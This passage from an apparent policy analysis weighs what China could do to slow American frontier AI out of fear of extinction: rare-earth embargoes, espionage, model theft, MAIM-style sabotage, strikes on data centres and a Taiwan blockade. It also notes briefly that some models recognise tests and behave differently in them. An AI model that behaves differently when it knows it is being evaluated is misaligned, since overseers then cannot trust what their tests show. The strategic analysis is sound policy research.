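| Investigations and merger reviews | Months | Medium for suppliers | Foreign companies leave | Other markets | Low |
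| Keeping researchers and companies | Years | Medium | Lost contacts and investment | Other recruits | Low |
| Free models | Months | Low | Lost income | Better models, patient investors | High |

Restricting rare-earth exports would put the most pressure on other countries at the lowest direct cost to China. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, puts China's exports of all restricted products at just over $11 billion in 2025. The IEA estimates that fully enforcing the rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. That figure includes the full value of every product that contains the materials, so it is an upper limit on the damage. Nearly half of it is in the car industry. Using the controls to delay a few American data centres would also shut German and Japanese car factories and alienate governments whose support Beijing would want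 for an AI agreement.

The threat will also weaken with use. After China cut off Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010, Japanese industry and government reduced the country's demand for them by 30%. The IEA expects a fully diversified supply of magnet materials to need about $60 billion of investment over ten years, and estimates that a one-year emergency stockpile for the countries outside China would cost around $200 million a year. American agencies have already lent money to refineries and mines, and started a $12 billion mineral stockpile. But magnets will remain a bottleneck, since factories outside China are expected to meet less than a fifth of demand there in 2035. A full embargo would probably still do serious damage for several more years, but Beijing will have less reason each year to hold it in reserve.

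In 2025 the pressure won concessions on tariffs and chip exports, which Trump could grant without giving up anything he thought vital. Stopping America's leading AI projects would be a much larger concession. An embargo, like an attack, might instead persuade American officials to speed up AI development. They could give AI companies priority for scarce materials and leave carmakers short. The Cairo Review essay argues that American chip controls similarly pushed China to build its own chip industry, while making safety cooperation harder.

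A narrower demand might have a better chance. Beijing could offer to make the suspension of its export controls permanent if Washington accepted joint testing or a shared limit on training, so American leaders would gain something by agreeing. The January deadlines are a natural occasion to make the offer. Because Beijing would be giving up leverage it also wants for disputes over tariffs and Taiwan, the offer would be stronger evidence of its fears about AI than another embargo would be.

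## Covert and military options: espionage, sabotage and force

An embargo would leave American developers with the chips and models they already have. Beijing would need spies, hackers or its armed forces to copy or damage those. Chinese hackers have broken into American infrastructure for years, but no public evidence connects their operations with a fear of extinction, and Beijing has never publicly threatened to attack a foreign AI project.

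The table lists the options roughly from mildest to most severe. The delays are guesses, because no government is publicly known to have sabotaged another's frontier AI project.

| Step | What it could achieve | Likely delay to American AI | How Washington would probably read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on progress | Earlier warning of a dangerous project | None | Ordinary espionage, or preparation for theft |
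| Stealing models | A smaller American lead | None | An attempt to win the race |
| Covert sabotage | Lost training time, damaged equipment | Weeks to months | A hostile act, once traced |
| Open threats against data centres | Bargaining power, if Washington believes them | None unless Washington gives way | Blackmail |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Far fewer new advanced chips | Grows with the length of the blockade | An attempt to take Taiwan |
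| Strikes on data centres | Destroyed sites | Months, perhaps years | War |

### Known Chinese intrusions

In February 2024 agencies from America and several allies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of organisations that supply energy, water, transport and communications, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought these targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt the services in a crisis or war. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva that December. Beijing publicly denies responsibility.

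Another group, Salt Typhoon, hacked at least nine American telecoms companies. Investigators think it was gathering intelligence, including from the phones of senior politicians. They did not say AI was the purpose of either campaign. But data centres need electricity and water, so access like Volt Typhoon's might also be useful against AI developers.

The best-documented theft from an American AI company was the work of one employee, the Google engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he had founded a company in China and had applied to a Chinese talent programme by promising to help the country build computing infrastructure of international standard. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a group probably based in China had sent its staff malicious emails, without success. In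 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

Investigators therefore describe the motives as intelligence, an advantage in a war over Taiwan, money, and catching up with American technology. The state security minister also fears that American models could be used as cyberweapons, which would be another good reason to spy on the companies that build them. None of these motives requires believing that AI might kill everyone.

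### Spying on a project and stealing its models

A government that did hold this belief would first want to know how close the Americans were. Spying wouldn't delay them, but it could show that an alarming project was harmless, or give Beijing time to negotiate about a dangerous one. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo describes a report that circulated in the Trump White House and found that all the new American AI data centres were exposed to Chinese spies. Beijing can also learn a lot from American newspapers, as the November reports about worried laboratory staff showed.

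Stealing a model is a bigger step. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judge that China could very likely steal a current American model. The theft would help most if Beijing's main fear was American domination, because it would narrow the gap in abilities. A commenter on their article called theft a kind of sabotage for this reason. But China might still lack the computing power to use a stolen model as widely as its owner does.

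If Beijing's main fear was extinction, stealing a model would usually make things worse, because two countries would then have a model that neither could control. Theft could help if Chinese scientists tested the model, found a danger that its developer had missed or hidden, and warned the world. But to publish convincing evidence, they would have to reveal the theft. Washington would probably respond by locking down American laboratories, which would make the next dangerous project harder for Beijing to detect.

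### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in March 2025. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it might destroy everyone. In their view, rival states would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project before it was complete. Expecting this, no state would dare to try for a monopoly.

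The sabotage would escalate from spying and covert interference in training to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and could end in attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The threatened state can back down at any point.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as the situation AI powers are already in, and said governments should try to make it more stable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes doing so through an agreed escalation ladder, talks about which projects are intolerable, inspections, and restraint in hardening AI projects against sabotage. It argues that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that open rules would make such attacks rarer.

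The claim that MAIM already operates is hard to reconcile with the evidence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, that aim to stop AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer a similar objection by saying that norms adapt, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but their answer defends MAIM as a prediction, not as a description of current behavior. Some sabotage could be happening in secret, but it would not deter anyone if its victims never noticed it.

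Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, turned the theory into three claims and gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it hold:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China will then act, and will delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

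Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The first two alone give 42%, so on Delaney's figures there is also a 17% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI but Washington refuses to back down. Sabotage would therefore lead to a continuing confrontation about two-thirds as often as it led to American restraint.

Michael Mazarr of RAND gives a reason to doubt the first figure. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If the first claim were only 20% likely, the total would fall to about 7%. But Delaney is forecasting what China will believe, and expects its awareness to grow.

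The published debate about MAIM is almost entirely American. No Chinese military text adopting the idea, and no detailed Chinese academic study of it, is widely known outside China, though such work could exist in journals that few foreigners read. Chinese strategists have long written about paralysing an enemy's information systems in war, and those systems could easily include data centres. But these writings are about winning a war that has already begun, so they do not show that Beijing would start one to prevent a dangerous training run.

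### Whether Beijing could see the danger in time

A state planning sabotage has to know which project to attack. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments will watch chips, computing power and data centres, and may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's success surprised senior American officials in early 2025, although American agencies had followed Chinese AI for years. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China for now, because American laboratories are more open and badly protected, but Chinese spies would still need to follow at least a dozen of them.

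False alarms are as dangerous as missed ones. Suppose 5% of the large projects that Beijing watches are close to escaping control, and that its analysts would flag 80% of these and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of their alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real danger is rare.

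Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it and respond. They hope the threat of sabotage will also persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, so it would need the inspections first.

Espionage would be less useful to Beijing if it feared extinction than if it feared American power. A spy can find out how many chips a company has and how well its model performs. But even stealing every document in the laboratory might not show Beijing whether anyone can control the model, because the company's own researchers may not know. Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

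### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that sabotage becomes justified when AI research is fully automated. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could act. Progress towards that point is also gradual, because each model does a little more of the researchers' work than the last, and no single step seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami and contrast it with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable.

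Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack on the power grid is unusual and plainly hostile, whereas every AI company routinely trains better models. China's own developers would cross the proposed line too. Zhipu wants its next model to be fully self-training, so Beijing would have to stop Zhipu before it could convincingly object to the same work in California.

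MIRI would prefer a much earlier limit, either on making advanced chips or on how many anyone may gather in one place. Inspectors can see both more easily. A limit that early would give people time to react, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless AI.

### Stuxnet, Osirak and dispersed computing

Sabotaging a training run probably wouldn't set a developer back for long. MIRI points out that developers watch runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Damage to equipment would take longer to repair. The precedent usually cited is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted making it.

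MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected roughly 1,000 centrifuges, only about 11% of those it could have affected. American officials reportedly believed that it had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics reply that Iran soon replaced the machines and had about 19,000 by 2013. Defenders of the operation can answer that even a modest delay left more time for the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement.

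An attack on the same scale would delay an AI developer much less. If the developer's computing power normally doubles every year and new chips keep arriving after the attack, losing 11% of that power sets it back by about two months, losing a fifth by about four months, and losing half by a year.

The other precedent is Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed on June 7, 1981, before it had started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Defenders of the raid note that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later, when defeat in the Gulf War ended its programme.

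Critics, including the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs and that the raid drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret effort. One former Iraqi scientist said the nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. After 1991, inspectors found major facilities that foreign intelligence services had missed. An attack on a visible American data centre could have a similar effect, and American companies would have far more money to rebuild with than Iraq had.

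Iraq had one such reactor, whereas AI developers have many sites. Mazarr says that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier training needs data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. These claims are partly about different sites. A few enormous data centres may be essential to the next frontier model, while hundreds of other sites could together train a somewhat weaker one. The case for sabotage is stronger when a dangerous model needs fewer sites. Better algorithms, or training spread over several locations, would weaken it.

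A MIRI analyst had seen several war games in which players representing China and the United States sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides made slower progress, but spying, cyberattacks and even strikes never stopped AI development. These few games are better evidence of the players' assumptions than of what would happen. A permanent slowdown might still be worthwhile to a government that expected safety research to catch up.

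### Whether Washington would believe a threat

Beijing could openly threaten to attack a particular project unless the developer stopped. This would make its wishes clearer than covert sabotage would. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage deters even when nobody can tell who did it, and also that early attacks can show a rival what the attacker will not tolerate. A single attack can hardly do both, because an anonymous failure in a data centre comes with no demand, and adding one invites retaliation.

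The risk of American retaliation is a strong reason to doubt the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be far more dangerous, since China's known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads and Washington would have minutes to guess whether the attack was nuclear. Leaders in Beijing might well prefer some risk of American dominance to a large risk of nuclear war. The choice is closer if they think the American project will probably kill everyone, but for the threat to be credible, American officials would have to believe that Chinese leaders think this. Delaney also points out that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" without acting on them.

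*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. Without such a strategy, Beijing can't be sure how Washington would respond to a cyberattack on an American laboratory, and might underestimate the response.

Many American strategists would rather make attacks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more able to survive disruption. Mazarr wants the American and Chinese governments to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and America to disperse and protect its data centres. The promise would calm both sides, but dispersed and hidden data centres would be harder for Chinese inspectors to find if the two countries ever agreed to limit training.

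### The data centres that Iran attacked

Data centres have already become targets in war. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery services across the region. Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) says they were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

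The strikes did lasting physical damage. Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline, and the company said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Iran had claimed a further attack, with cruise missiles, on the company's Bahrain hub in July (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

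The effect on Amazon as a whole was small. Most customers moved their work to other regions, and the company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors hesitate about AI in the Emirates. A campus built to train frontier models would be harder to replace than an ordinary cloud site, so an attack on one could cause a longer delay.

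Iran also threatened a specific AI project. In April its Revolutionary Guards released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The Guards were trying to deter those attacks during a war, and their demand had nothing to do with what OpenAI trained at the campus.

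Outsiders still disagree about why Iran carried out the March strikes. The Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, and an Iranian news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the site's military role. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work. An analysis on Georgia Tech's website notes that Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries, and that the four that struck data centres were a small share of those that hit civilian targets. Iran may have hit the data centres simply because they were easy targets.

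A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia or Texas would start a war between two nuclear powers. Iran, by contrast, was already under attack when it struck, and it hit buildings in small neighbouring states.

### A blockade of Taiwan

Beijing could disrupt the supply of chips much closer to home, in Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all those that American developers use for training. It has begun production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan, which imports almost all its energy. A blockade could therefore stop the factories without damaging them. The Chinese military practised blockading Taiwan's main ports in December 2025.

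A complete blockade would slow American AI more than any shortage of rare earths. If American computing power normally doubles every year, stopping all new chips for a year would leave developers with half the computing power they had planned, and stopping them for two years would leave a quarter. If a war destroyed the factories, the shortage could last several years, since a new factory takes about three years to build. But developers could move their existing chips from serving customers to training, so a project already close to superintelligence might hardly slow down.

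Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would reduce world output by about 5% in its first year, and a war by about 10%. A blockade would also cut Chinese companies off from Taiwanese chips, but Huawei's suppliers in China would keep working, so it would probably narrow the American lead in AI. The American navy could also intervene. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, and Delaney adds that once such a war had begun, attacks on AI sites in America would seem less outlandish.

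Washington would almost certainly not see a blockade of Taiwan as a safety measure, since China's claim to the island is much older than its interest in AI. Beijing could try to show that its purpose was AI safety by offering to lift the blockade in return for limits on training, without demanding any change in Taiwan's status. Few Americans would expect it to keep its word, and the Chinese public might find it strange to end the blockade for an AI agreement.

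### Proving a safety motive

Arnold writes that there is "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to beat it. An intruder in the rival's network could be doing either. Sabotage is just as ambiguous, since it would help Chinese companies whatever the motive. Beijing could publish the evidence that had alarmed it, but this would reveal how its spies got in, and American officials would suspect that the documents were fake.

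China's conduct at home would be more convincing. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own companies in exchange for an American slowdown.

Suppose that after a Chinese attack on an American AI project, American officials think there is a 5% chance that fear of extinction motivated it. China then stops its own largest projects and lets foreign inspectors confirm it. If a frightened government would do this half the time and an ordinary rival 5% of the time, their estimate rises to about 34%. Most officials would still expect a trick, perhaps a hidden project that would overtake the damaged American one.

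The timing of any halt to China's own AI projects would also affect how Americans judged an attack. If China halted them months before attacking, it would give up progress without gaining anything from American losses, so the halt would be much harder to explain as a cover for rivalry. If it halted them only after an attack, Americans could suspect it of trying to limit retaliation.
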